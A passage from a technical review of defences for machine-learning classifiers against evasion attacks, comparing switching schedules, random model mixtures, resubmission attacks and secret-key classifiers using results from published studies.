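| Schedule | 900-query attack: success on one try | 900-query attack: average total queries | 900-query attack: share of queries with a working example | 3,000-query attack: average total queries |
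|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1,000 | 100% | 900 | 10% | Never succeeds |
| Memoryless | 41% | 1,460 | 41% | 19,100 |
| Memoryless with a limit of 2,000 | 49% | 1,320 | 36% | Never succeeds |
| Wait of 500, then memoryless | 45% | 1,730 | 22% | About 150,000 |

The fixed wait works well against these two attacks. With it, the 900-query attack takes more effort than under any other schedule in the table, and the 3,000-query attack takes almost eight times as much effort as under the plain memoryless schedule. This is because the gap lengths vary less, so fewer pools last a very long time.

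But the wait helps short attacks. Any attack that needs 500 queries or fewer is certain to succeed if it begins just after a replacement, and most of the successful attacks in the malware study needed well below that number. This weakness doesn't appear in FlipIt because its attacker takes control instantly. When an attacker has to send hundreds of queries first, a model of the timing needs to include the length of the attack.

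### PLADD: attacks that take time

*Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (Jones, Outkin and colleagues, 2015) adds attacker learning to the FlipIt game. PLADD stands for Probabilistic Learning Attacker, Dynamic Defender. An attack succeeds after a random delay, and later attacks tend to be faster because the attacker has learned something about the system. The defender has two moves. A "take" recovers control of the system but doesn't affect any attack in progress. A "morph" also cancels the attack in progress and removes the advantage the attacker gained by learning.

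Replacing a model pool is supposed to be a morph. If most of an attacker's progress carries over to the new pool, though, the replacement is closer to a take, which affects how useful it is to know the schedule. Jones and colleagues give an example in which the defender takes control at regular intervals and every attack lasts exactly three quarters of an interval. An attacker who starts immediately after each take has control for the last quarter of every interval. An attacker who instead waits slightly more than a quarter of an interval succeeds just after the next take and controls nearly the whole of that interval. Repeating this every second interval doubles the average time in control and halves the number of attacks. Waiting works only because a take leaves the attack running, whereas a morph would cancel it.

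Waiting provably never helps if an attack's chance of succeeding at a given moment is highest early on and falls steadily afterwards. Query attacks may not fit this pattern, because an attack that has to trace the boundary between two labels rarely succeeds in its first few queries and is most likely to succeed later.

Jones and colleagues showed that a defender who uses only regular takes can always make attacks unprofitable by shortening the interval between them, provided the average attack time is finite. In the basic model, where the attacker starts again as soon as the defender retakes control, the interval doesn't need to be secret because the deterrence comes from the attacker's costs. They didn't model attackers who infer the schedule during the game and adapt to it, though they acknowledged that the game gives attackers the information to do so. They also found that moving isn't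 always worthwhile once the cost of deterrence is considered, and that as conditions change, the best policy can jump from never using morphs to using them as often as possible.

*Moving Target Defense for Service-oriented Mission-critical Networks* (Ergenç, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) uses PLADD to calculate timetables of defensive moves for networks such as those in cars and aircraft. The program takes a maximum number of moves and several attack scenarios, each a list of attacks with known durations. It finds one timetable for all the scenarios that minimises the time between each successful attack and the defender's next move. In most tests the attacker held the system for about 15% to 25% of the time. Allowing more moves reduced this to about 10% to 12%, but further moves brought little improvement.

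These results assume that the attacker neither learns nor sees the timetable. The program fixes every move in advance. It never reuses a network configuration, so that the attacker cannot find a pattern in them, but it does nothing similar to disguise the times of the moves. An attacker who obtained the timetable could plan around it, as could one who knows Morphence's fixed schedule. The researchers also generated the attack durations, from ranges based loosely on reported incidents, because real data were scarce.

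### A random timer in a radio system

Tests of random timing with actual models are harder to find. Hoque and Rahbari's *Deep Learning Models as Moving Targets to Counter Modulation Classification Attacks* uses random timing to protect radio transmissions. An eavesdropper can train a classifier to recognise the modulation scheme, the way a transmitter encodes bits in a radio wave, and use the result to jam the signal or analyse the traffic. The defender disguises the scheme with small changes to the signal, so here the defender makes the adversarial examples. One of five models and one of five algorithms generate the changes, and a scheduler based on a random walk determines when to switch to another pair.

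When the pair never changed, an attacker who improved the classifier over four attempts eventually identified the modulation every time. When the pair changed between attempts, the attacker's success rate stayed at about 40%. With four modulation schemes in the data, random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

This shows that moving helped, but not that random timing did. Hoque and Rahbari didn't test a fixed timetable, which might have produced the same 40% if it also changed the pair before each new attempt. Their account of the scheduler is also unclear. The random walk selects a time step, but the move happens after M frames, where M is the number of steps in the walk. If M is fixed, so is the gap between moves. The transmitter also puts an unencrypted identifier for the current pair in each frame, so an eavesdropper who can read it sees every change as it happens. The schedule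 therefore has to stay unpredictable even to someone who knows exactly when the last move happened.

### When changing a secret at most doubles the work

Changing a secret more often has much less effect on an attacker who is simply guessing it. The standard example is address-space randomisation, which places parts of a program at random locations in memory so that an attacker doesn't know where to direct an exploit. *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) found that it gave limited protection on 32-bit computers because there were too few possible locations. The attack described in the paper broke into a protected web server in 216 seconds on average.

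Re-randomising the secret after every guess, the fastest possible schedule, only roughly doubles the average number of guesses an attacker needs, about as much as adding one bit to the secret. Suppose the secret has N equally likely values and the attacker can test one at a time. If the secret stays the same, each wrong guess rules out one value, and the attacker needs (N + 1)/2 guesses on average. If the defender chooses a new value after every guess, the attacker can't rule anything out, so each guess succeeds with probability 1/N and the average is N. For N = 65,536, the average rises from about 32,800 guesses to 65,536.

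The memoryless schedule can do more than this against a query attack, because each query depends on the progress made by earlier ones. Compared with a defence that never changes, it multiplies the average total number of queries by about (e^x − 1)/x, where x = c/Q. The multiplier is 1.05 when c is a tenth of Q, 1.6 when c is 900 and Q is 1,000, and 6.4 when c is three times Q. It reaches two when c is about 1.26 times Q, so most short query attacks need much less than twice as many queries.

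The limit of two applies more directly to an attacker who prepares a list of altered files offline and submits them one by one. If exactly one file in the list fools each pool, and that file is chosen independently and at random for each pool, replacing the pool after every submission at most doubles the average number of submissions the attacker needs. If the same files tend to fool every pool, the attacker needs even fewer, and no switching schedule can make up for that.

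### New models have to differ, and they have to be ready

The query-attack calculations above all assume that a replacement destroys the attacker's progress. If a fraction r of attacks continue unaffected after each replacement, the chance of success under a memoryless schedule rises to about e^(−(1 − r)c/Q). If we again use Morphence's carry-over rates as rough values for r, a 900-query attack succeeds on one try 46% of the time at the 13% rate and 83% at the 79% rate, compared with 41% when nothing carries over.

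A hard limit on the life of a pool also gives less protection when an attack can survive a replacement. Under a fixed Q of 1,000, a 3,000-query attack that starts just after one replacement has to survive two more. If r is 0.79 and independent from one replacement to the next, the attack survives both about 62% of the time, whereas in the earlier table it never succeeded. The limit guarantees that the defence will replace its models, but the protection depends on how much the new models differ from the old ones.

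Random timing also makes it harder to plan the supply of new pools. In the earlier example, a pool took an hour to make, and with a fixed Q of 7,200 the five reserve pools lasted for that hour. With memoryless replacements at the same average rate, the defence needs more than five new pools in about 38% of hours. When the reserve runs out, the defence has to keep the old pool or stop answering. Keeping the old pool gives the attacker the long uninterrupted period that the schedule was supposed to make rare.

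To reduce the chance of running out during the hour to 1%, the operator would have to raise the average to about 20,200 queries per pool, nearly three times the fixed value. This figure doesn't account for rebuilding the reserve afterwards. With a fixed wait as long as the training time, each new pool would always be ready before it was needed. But at ten queries a second, that wait is 36,000 queries, and any shorter attack would run uninterrupted if it began just after a replacement.

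## Does choosing a model at random for every query work better?

If a defence picks a model at random for every query, an attacker has no model replacement to wait for. Rashid and Such suggest this for coping with leaked settings. They argue that if a defence cycles through its models at prediction time, "randomly or strategically", an attacker can't reliably work out how often its answers change.

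But in their review of related work, they write that they "do not recommend randomization", which distinguishes their advice from a 2021 paper by Martin and colleagues on moving target defences. They don't explain further. They probably mean that randomness is no substitute for choosing good models and good probabilities, because elsewhere they list randomness among the acceptable ways to move. Game theory offers a way to calculate good probabilities.

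### Publishing the probabilities but not the draw

Suppose the email provider has two detectors, A and B, and attackers have two methods, a and b. The table shows how often each method evades each detector.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Even mix of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Attack b | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

In the Stackelberg game, the provider commits to a probability p of using detector A. The attacker knows p but not which detector will answer the next query, and chooses whichever attack succeeds more often:

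attack a: 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

attack b: 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

A provider that always uses A concedes 0.9, and one that always uses B concedes 0.8. As p rises, attack a does better and attack b does worse, so the provider does best when the two attacks do equally well. That happens at p = 0.5, where the provider concedes 0.55.

Hiding p would gain this provider nothing, because both attacks work equally well against an even mix. Hiding p helps only a provider that has chosen it badly. At p = 0.7, an attacker who knows p uses attack a and succeeds 69% of the time, while one who doesn't know p and picks an attack by coin toss succeeds 57% of the time. The provider still has to keep secret which detector it has drawn for each query until it returns the answer. An attacker who knew which detector was next would succeed 90% of the time against A and 80% against B, or 85% on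 average with an even mix.

An attacker can estimate the probability of each model being chosen, even if the probabilities are secret, by submitting the same file repeatedly. If model A catches a malicious file and model B misses it, the share of "benign" answers estimates the probability of using B. With 400 submissions, the estimate is accurate to within about five percentage points.

If the attacker also has attack c, which evades both detectors 75% of the time, they can succeed at least 75% of the time against any random mix of the two. Randomising therefore lowers the attacker's success rate by at most 5 percentage points compared with the best single detector. Song and colleagues saw this danger in MTDeep. They add that when only one model answers, the defence can't use disagreement between models to detect an attack.

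With more models and attacks, a computer can find the best probabilities by linear programming. If E_ij is the rate at which attack i evades model j, the defender looks for probabilities p_j that add up to 1 and make v as small as possible, subject to

Σ_j p_j · E_ij ≤ v for every attack i

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) builds such a table from leading attacks and defences. The table can include only attacks the defender has thought of. A provider that left out attack c would expect to concede 0.55 but would actually concede 0.75.

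This calculation assumes that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, but in practice their aims differ. A false alarm, for instance, harms the defender without necessarily helping the attacker. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) allows for different aims and shows that linear programming still finds the equilibria in its model. It also cites studies of sport in which players randomised at close to the equilibrium frequencies, probably by learning how often their opponents took each action. Attackers could learn a defence's probabilities in the same way.

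### Why MTDeep used only one model

For malware detection, MTDeep assigned all the probability to a single network, which is called a pure strategy. Rashid and Such attribute this to weaknesses in the design but don't give the payoffs that led to it. The two-detector example suggests two ways a pure strategy could arise.

Choosing a model at random doesn't help when a single model is better against every attack. If attack b evaded A 85% of the time instead of 30%, B would be the better detector against both attacks, and the provider should always use it. MTDeep's five models were all neural networks, so they may well have shared many weaknesses.

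The other is that attacks are rare. MTDeep's probabilities depend on attack intensity, the share α of queries that are adversarial. Suppose A mislabels 1% of ordinary files and B mislabels 5%. For each unit the provider raises p above 0.5, successful attacks increase by 0.7α and mistakes on ordinary files fall by 0.04(1 − α). The fall is larger than the increase when α is below 0.04/0.74, or about 5.4%. Below that share, the provider makes the fewest mistakes overall by always using A, even though attack a evades it 90% of the time.

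The correct solution to the game can therefore be a pure strategy, which leaves the operator with a defence that never changes. Rashid and Such advise operators to test whether a defence changes its answers, and to combine different families of model, such as random forests and support vector machines. Adding more models of the same kind may not help. DeepMTD had 20 models and was less robust than StratDef or Morphence, which had fewer.

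### What an attacker can learn from random answers

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, asked how accurately an attacker can copy a classifier by observing its decisions. An attacker with enough data can copy a single fixed classifier almost perfectly. If the defender could learn the classifier efficiently from examples, the attacker can too, by using the defender's answers as examples.

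A random choice between two classifiers limits how good the copy can be. Let Δ be the share of inputs on which the two disagree, and p the probability of using the first. However many answers the attacker collects, the best copy still disagrees with the defence with probability

Δ · min(p, 1 − p)

The attacker's best copy imitates the classifier that is chosen more often, and it mispredicts the defence's answer whenever the other classifier is chosen and disagrees. This error is largest when the two are chosen equally often, but accurate classifiers can't disagree very often. If two detectors each mislabel 5% of files, they disagree on at most 10% of them, so the best copy mispredicts at most 5% of the defence's answers. A copy that accurate could still work very well as the substitute model in a transfer attack.

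In an experiment on the Enron email collection, Vorobeychik and Li trained two spam filters on separate sets of features and chose between them at random for each query. This made the filters harder to copy when they had learned from few emails, but the advantage faded as the training data grew, probably because the filters became more alike.

They then weighed the attacker's copying error against the defender's ordinary mistakes. If β is the weight on copying error, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates of the less and more accurate classifiers, the defender should split evenly when

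βΔ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂)

and use only the more accurate classifier when the inequality is reversed. With Δ at 8% and error rates of 6% and 4%, the defender should randomise if β is above 0.2. The best policy jumps from one extreme to the other, with no gradual shift towards the better classifier. When Vorobeychik and Li modelled attacks directly, they found much the same pattern. An even split was best against targeted attacks, and a single classifier was typically best against indiscriminate ones. An attacker who has read the paper could guess either policy, so the operator shouldn't rely on hiding it.

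The practical difficulty is finding accurate models that fail on different inputs. Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to detect spam. Nine of the 57 features each appeared in at least 80% of its 100 trees, so an attacker could influence most of the trees by changing a few features. They then trained a new forest that relied less on such features, grouped its trees so that different groups shared few features, and drew a few trees from each group for every email.

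To test this, they simulated an attacker who changes random features of a malicious input until it gets through, then notes which feature was changed last. The attacker repeats this with other inputs to learn which features to change first. Fifty inputs were enough to learn a good order. On the spam data, the attacker had to change more features on average to evade the forest when it used random selection than when it didn't. On network traffic with only 14 features, random selection made little difference, perhaps because the trees had too few features to differ much.

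### Can a mixture beat every fixed classifier?

The two-detector example has a short list of attacks and models. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied the general game, in which the defender can choose any of a very broad class of classifiers and the attacker can change any input by a limited amount. They asked whether this game has a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning a fixed classifier and a fixed attack that neither side would do better by changing.

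There is a proof that no fixed classifier and attack are each the best response to the other, as long as the attacker incurs some small penalty for changing inputs. With this penalty, the attacker changes only inputs close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. This removes inputs of the original class from a strip on one side of the boundary, so the defender should relabel that strip. The old attack is then no longer the best one, so the attacker should change it too. No fixed classifier is therefore the most robust against every possible attack.

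Pinot and colleagues also proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture has a better worst case. Their analysis implies that an attack that works on all classifiers is never the best attack on any of them. Attack c fits this, because its 75% is lower than attack a's 90% against A and attack b's 80% against B. But 75% is still high enough to remove most of the benefit of mixing.

They built a mixture for CIFAR-10 and measured 55% accuracy under an adaptive version of the PGD attack, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. These figures now look too favourable. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag argued that adaptive PGD gives a false sense of security against random mixtures. Using an attack designed for mixtures, they found that the mixtures were more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained models.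 This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a better mixture exists, but it shows that training one and testing it properly is difficult.

In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) allowed the attacker to randomise as well. They proved that the game then has no duality gap, which means that the result is the same whichever side reveals its probabilities first, provided both use their best strategies. In the two-detector example, the provider can publish its even mix and still limit the attacker to a success rate of at most 55%. An attacker who announces that they will use attack a with probability 5/12 and attack b otherwise still succeeds 55% of the time, whatever the provider does.

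A defender who chooses models with the best probabilities can publish those probabilities without helping the attacker, and keep only the draws secret. This is as close as a setting comes to satisfying Kerckhoffs's principle. But the result applies only to a single attempt with each input, and it doesn't guarantee that the attacker's success rate will be low.

### Attacks that average over the random choice

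An attacker who knows the models and probabilities can design an example to fool the mixture as a whole. If L_j(x′) measures how wrong model j is about the altered input x′, the attacker looks for the x′ that maximises

Σ_j p_j · L_j(x′)

If the defence adds random noise to each input instead of choosing among a few models, there are too many possible noise values to list. The attacker samples some of them, works out which change to the input would increase the loss for each, and averages those changes. Researchers call this method Expectation over Transformation.

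*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier defence that applied random transformations to images. Its designers had claimed that randomness made the network much more robust, but attackers later defeated the defence with similar attacks, applying the same transformations while building their adversarial examples.

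Averaging doesn't always find the best attack on a mixture. Suppose fooling model A requires increasing a feature and fooling model B requires decreasing it. The two directions may cancel out when averaged, and the attacker may conclude that neither change helps, although either would fool one of the models. A test based only on averaging can therefore make a mixture look safer than it is.

Averaging also takes much more work for an attacker who has to query the real defence. Suppose one version of a file gets through 55% of the time and a slightly altered version 65% of the time. The attacker would have to submit each version about 190 times before the difference was twice its standard error, and a query attack may need hundreds of such comparisons. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness makes query attacks harder, and they mainly criticise defences meant to withstand white-box attackers.

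The malware attacks that Rashid and Such used don't compare versions like this, because they stop at the first "benign" label. Against a random defence, the attacker may get that label by luck, with a file that fools only some of the models. If so, the attacker can submit the file again.

### What happens when the attacker submits the same file again

Lucas and colleagues describe an attacker who needs only one success and can keep resubmitting the same input, without having to improve it or see any scores. They call the attacker's advantage the "Nag Factor", after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

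If a random defence classifies an input correctly with probability p, and each submission brings an independent draw, the probability that it classifies the input correctly N times in a row is

p^N

At p = 0.9, the chance that the defence stops every submission of the same input falls to 35% after ten submissions and 12% after 20. A fixed defence, which makes one random draw and uses it for every query, has the same average accuracy on the first submission, but resubmitting the same input never changes the answer. If every input has p = 0.9, the fixed defence stops 90% of them on average, however many times the attacker resubmits them.

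The comparison holds on average across inputs, but not for each one. A fixed defence that gets an input wrong gets it wrong every time, whereas a random one might still stop it on the first few attempts. Resubmission therefore helps someone trying to get any one file through more than it helps someone who needs every submission to succeed.

The two-detector example shows how quickly the benefit of mixing can disappear. Suppose that whether a file made with attack a fools A is independent of whether it fools B. Then 18% of these files fool both detectors and 74% fool exactly one. The even mix lets through each of the latter half the time, so the chance of at least one success in N submissions is

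0.18 + 0.74 · (1 − 0.5^N)

With random selection, the attacker's success rate is 55% after one submission, 74% after two and 83% after three. If the provider always used B, attack b would succeed with 80% of files, and resubmitting the same file would not help. By the third submission, random selection is therefore worse than using the best single detector.

### Comparing random and fixed versions of the same defence

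Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on a real defence, randomised smoothing, which makes n copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the most common label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes to estimate how often the defence would misclassify it. They then compared this with a version that used the same noise patterns for every query. The random version was less robust to repeated submissions at every value of n they tested, including the 100 used by the method's designers. Its accuracy fell as the attacker made more attempts, while the fixed version's stayed the same.

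Randomness did little to help two of the three defences studied resist white-box attacks. The random and fixed versions of smoothing became about equally robust once each vote included around five noisy copies. The random and fixed versions of a second defence, which adds noise and then adjusts the image to look more like its training data, performed almost identically.

The third defence adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise together with any adversarial change. With one fixed noise pattern, its accuracy under attack was 67%. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and using three raised it to 88%, the same as the fully random version.

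Lucas and colleagues reasonably conclude that most of the robustness comes from the diffusion model. But full randomness does 21 percentage points better than one fixed pattern, which suggests that some variation in the noise helps against this attack, although a few patterns are enough. An attacker could eventually cancel the benefit by submitting the same image repeatedly. If the random version classifies every attacked image correctly 88% of the time, the share it gets right every time falls to 68% after three submissions and 60% after four. That share falls more slowly if some images are always classified correctly and others are usually wrong, so the attacker needs at least four submissions to bring the random version below the fixed one.

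Randomised smoothing can come with a certificate, a guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. Fixing the noise loses this guarantee, because the certificate relies on fresh random noise and an attacker who knows the fixed patterns can design an example around them. In the experiments, attackers who knew the patterns gained almost no advantage when the defence used at least five copies, but experiments with existing attacks can't replace the guarantee.

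A defence is also easier to test if it always gives the same answer for the same input. Lucas and colleagues searched for adversarial examples by checking a grid of points in a small slice of the space around each image. On one deterministic defence, the grid search found 95% of the images they knew to be vulnerable, while PGD with a single starting point found only 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%. The defence had therefore made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without removing them. Random answers would complicate this check, because a point that fails once might succeed on the next query. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible and testing a fixed version of any random defence.

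### How persistence affects StratDef

Of the moving defences that Rashid and Such tested, StratDef was the only one whose repeat evasion rate fell below 100%. In the black-box transfer attack, it averaged 95% on DREBIN, 65.4% on AndroZoo and 53% on SLEIPNIR. An average of 53% means that a successful adversarial example fails about half the time when the attacker submits it again. But if every example had a 53% chance on each attempt, the probability of at least one success in three attempts would be

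1 − 0.47³ ≈ 90%

This is an upper limit, because the 53% is an average and the success rate may vary widely between examples. Suppose StratDef was using one of its two-model configurations that choose the same model 98.55% of the time, and each example fooled exactly one of the two models. For the average to be 53%, about 53% of the examples would have to fool the frequently chosen model and 47% the rarely chosen one. Three attempts would then succeed only 55% of the time, because the first group would almost always succeed on the first attempt and the second would rarely succeed at all. Rashid and Such don't report how the rates varied between examples, so the real figure could be anywhere between 55% and the upper limit.

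### Counting submissions, or fixing the draw for each input

A designer can respond to Lucas and colleagues by reporting how often the defence stops all N attempts, where N is the number an attacker can realistically make, instead of its accuracy on one attempt. A low usage limit keeps N small for each account. Rashid and Such also recommend combining moving target defences with stateful detection, which could recognise the same file when it arrives again. The detector has to allow for honest repetition, since thousands of customers may receive the same newsletter.

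The provider could instead use the file itself to calculate which detector checks it. Different files would still go to different detectors, but a given file would always go to the same one, so resubmitting it would achieve nothing. On a first submission, the attacker's success rate would still be 0.55 with the even mix, compared with 0.8 if one detector checked every file.

This scheme is weak against an attacker who changes the file slightly. Adding one harmless feature makes it a different input, which may go to the other detector. If each version gets an independent draw, p^N applies again, except that the attacker has to make N versions of the file instead of sending one version N times. For malware, that can take very little effort. To prevent this, the defence would have to recognise near-copies and send them all to the same detector, which again requires a similarity threshold. It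 would also have to stop the attacker from calculating the choice in advance, or they could keep altering the file offline until it would go to a detector it fools.

A stateful defence could also randomise its refusals. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý et al., 2014) studied a similar idea for network intrusion detection. A detector's operating point sets the balance between false alarms and missed attacks. The paper found that choosing randomly among several operating points forces a rational attacker to use less efficient attacks and substantially lowers the detector's expected loss.

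Random refusals would at first disrupt Feng and colleagues' search for a safe spacing, because the search rules out a spacing if the defence refuses even one of 20 noisy copies. If the defence also refused 5% of all queries at random, all 20 copies would get through only 36% of the time, even at a perfectly safe spacing. But the attacker could adapt by allowing a few refusals in each batch and looking for the spacing at which the refusal rate stops falling. The defence would also refuse at least 5% of honest customers' queries, compared with Blacklight's 0.2%.

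## Can a secret key do what a secret setting cannot?

Unlike a random draw, a key stays in use for thousands of queries, and an attacker may learn something about it from every answer. But a key can have far more possible values than a similarity threshold or a switching budget, so several research groups have built classifiers in which everything is public except a key.

### Shuffling the pixels before classification

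Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, tested the idea in a very simple form on pictures of 28 × 28 pixels:

1. The defender draws a random key, which determines one ordering of the 784 pixels.
2. The defender rearranges every training image into that order and trains an ordinary neural network on the results.
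3. For each query, the defence rearranges the pixels in the same way, classifies the rearranged image and returns the label.

The attacker knows the method, the network's architecture and the training data, and can see the label for any input, but cannot see the key or the rearranged image. Taran and colleagues admit that anyone who saw the rearranged image could easily work out the key.

The defence targets attacks that follow the gradient, the direction of change that increases the classifier's error fastest. An attacker normally calculates it by working backwards through the network to the pixels. Without the key, the attacker can't work back past the shuffle.

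They used 1,000 test images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. The FGSM attack changes the pixels in a single step. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, and they ran it with three ways of measuring the size of the change. The table gives the error rates.

| Images and attack | Undefended, ordinary images | Undefended, attacked | Keyed, ordinary images | Keyed, attacked |
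|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 1% | 100% | 3% | 8.6% to 14.5% |
| MNIST, FGSM | 1% | 92.1% | 1.4% | 18% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 7.5% | About 100% | 11.5% | 12.1% to 13.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | 8.6% | 60.6% | 11.2% | 27.5% |

Taran and colleagues seem to have built the altered images against the undefended network and then tested them on the keyed one. If so, this was a transfer attack that made no allowance for the shuffle. The Carlini–Wagner attack is a poor choice for a transfer attack, because it looks for the smallest change that fools one network, and that change is unlikely to fool another. The cruder FGSM raised the keyed network's error rate by about 16 percentage points on both collections without using the key. They left gradient-free attacks and colour photographs to future work.

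### Keys for larger images

Shuffling a whole image destroys the shapes in it. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, found that this reduced accuracy on ordinary images to 65% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for ImageNet. They instead divided each image into small blocks and used a secret key to change every block in the same way. One version shuffled the values within a block, another inverted half of them, and a third encrypted half of them.

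With blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, the encrypted version correctly classified 92.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 91.5% of images altered by PGD. A network with a fast form of adversarial training classified 46% correctly under the same attack. However, AprilPyone and Kiya assumed that the attacker never sees an answer produced with the correct key. Even their query attacks ran against the model with the attacker's own key. That assumption doesn't hold for an email provider's malware detector, which gives everyone, including attackers, answers produced with the correct key.

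### Ten bits against 296

A key's size in bits is the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of equally likely values. If an attacker knows that a switching budget is a whole number no larger than 1,000, it carries at most

log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits

A secret ordering of 64 image blocks has 64! possible values, or about 1.3 × 10⁸⁹, so it carries

log₂ 64! ≈ 296 bits

An attacker making a million guesses a second could try every budget in a thousandth of a second, but would need more than 10⁷⁵ years to try every ordering. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) counts n! possible keys for shuffling n values, so shuffling the 48 values in a 4 × 4 colour block gives about 203 bits. These figures are upper limits, because software that generates the ordering from a 64-bit random seed can produce at most 2⁶⁴ orderings.

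Even a 64-bit key is far too long to guess by trial and error through a classifier, but an attacker can succeed without identifying it. Let s be the share of keys under which the classifier mislabels an altered input. An attacker who knows nothing about the key succeeds on the first try with probability s, however many keys there are. If s is 0.6, the first try has a 60% chance of working whether the key has 10 bits or 296.

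### An attack that never finds the key

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, broke the block-shuffling defence without recovering the ordering. Their attacker has the trained network and the training data but not the key, which is what AprilPyone and Kiya had allowed. The attacker leaves the stolen network f unchanged and puts a small trainable layer h in front of it, where the secret shuffle used to be. Training then adjusts h to minimise the average of

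L(f(h(x)), y)

over the training images x and their correct labels y, where L is the loss. The new layer doesn't have to reproduce the shuffle. It only has to feed the network something that the network classifies correctly. The attacker can then calculate gradients through both parts and build adversarial examples as usual.

Block shuffling had kept 69% robust accuracy against transfer attacks under one of the two limits on the size of the change. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly both before and after the attack. The bypass reduced it to 0% under both limits. Taran and colleagues had argued that an attacker who can't see the rearranged image couldn't train a bypass. That may still be true for an attacker without the network's weights, but an attacker who has them needs only labelled images to train one.

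Rusu and colleagues also designed a keyed defence, LINAC, which held up better. For each image, it trains a tiny neural network to predict the colour at each position, then passes that network's internal values to the classifier. A 64-bit key fixes the tiny network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the pixels. LINAC's accuracy was 93% on ordinary images, and the bypass cut it to 35% under the first limit and 61% under the second. Rusu and colleagues do not claim that LINAC is robust.

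They also tested 100,000 random keys against LINAC and found none that came close to the right one. They then trained ten copies of the defence with their own keys and built adversarial examples against those, which left robust accuracy at 76% under the first limit. Examples built against an ordinary adversarially trained model, with no key, reduced it to 39%. Attacking copies of the keyed defence was therefore much less effective than attacking a model without a key, perhaps because gradients through the copies were themselves unreliable.

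### What the answers give away

To an attacker who can only query it, a classifier with one fixed key behaves like any other fixed classifier, so a query attack can work even if the attacker doesn't know the key exists. *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) acknowledges that such attacks still apply to earlier keyed defences. It proposes that several models with different keys and block sizes vote on the label. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2019) likewise sends each input through several keyed channels and combines the scores. A companion paper, *Robustification of deep net classifiers by key based diversified aggregation with pre-filtering* (2019), reports high robustness to OnePixel, an attack that needs no gradients but changes very few pixels.

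Voting makes an attack harder if the models fail on different inputs, but the group still gives a fixed answer to each input, and the attacker can search for an input that fools the majority. Rusu and colleagues don't show how long that search would take for a single key, because their attacker couldn't query the live classifier either.

Researchers who did allow queries found that keys could leak quickly. In *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*, Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015) attacked a network intrusion detector whose learned model and scores both depend on a key. An attacker who could see the detector's responses recovered the key with a small number of queries. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) describes a similar attack on another intrusion detector, which used a secret mask to decide how to process each packet. An attacker who knew the mask could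 evade the detector more easily than if it had used no randomisation.

### Why encryption can do better

Cryptographers expect a cipher to withstand this kind of probing. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks messages and sees their encryptions under the secret key. The attacker then receives the encryption of one of two messages and has to say which it is. *CIPHR* (2026), a paper on protecting chip designs, gives the standard limit on the attacker's chance of being right as

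1/2 + ξ(λ)

where λ is the key size and ξ(λ) becomes negligible as λ grows. A longer key brings the attacker closer to a coin toss, even after many queries. None of the keyed classifiers above has a comparable guarantee that relates key size to the chance of finding an adversarial example.

Part of the difficulty is that a classifier must give correct labels to honest users who don't have the key, and those labels show where its boundaries lie. A cipher's output can look random to anyone without the key. Taran and colleagues borrowed one condition from cryptography, that the key should contain at least as much uncertainty as the input. Shannon's perfect secrecy also requires a new key for every message, but their classifier uses the same ordering for every image.

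Wrong keys also reveal more than they should. With a good cipher, a nearly correct key is as useless as any other wrong key. With LINAC, random wrong keys gave about 30% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing among ten labels. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021), which uses keys to stop people running a stolen model, tested an attacker who starts with a guessed key and rearranges it according to whether accuracy improves. The attack produced a usable key for the encrypted version of the block transformation, but not for shuffling or inversion. The encrypted values carry almost no information, so the model relies on the unencrypted ones, and the attacker can tell from the accuracy when the guess has put those in the right places.

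Rusu and colleagues cite theoretical arguments that a classifier could be secure even though adversarial examples exist, because finding them would take too much computation. They note that building such a classifier for images is still an open problem.

### Watermark detectors had the same problem earlier

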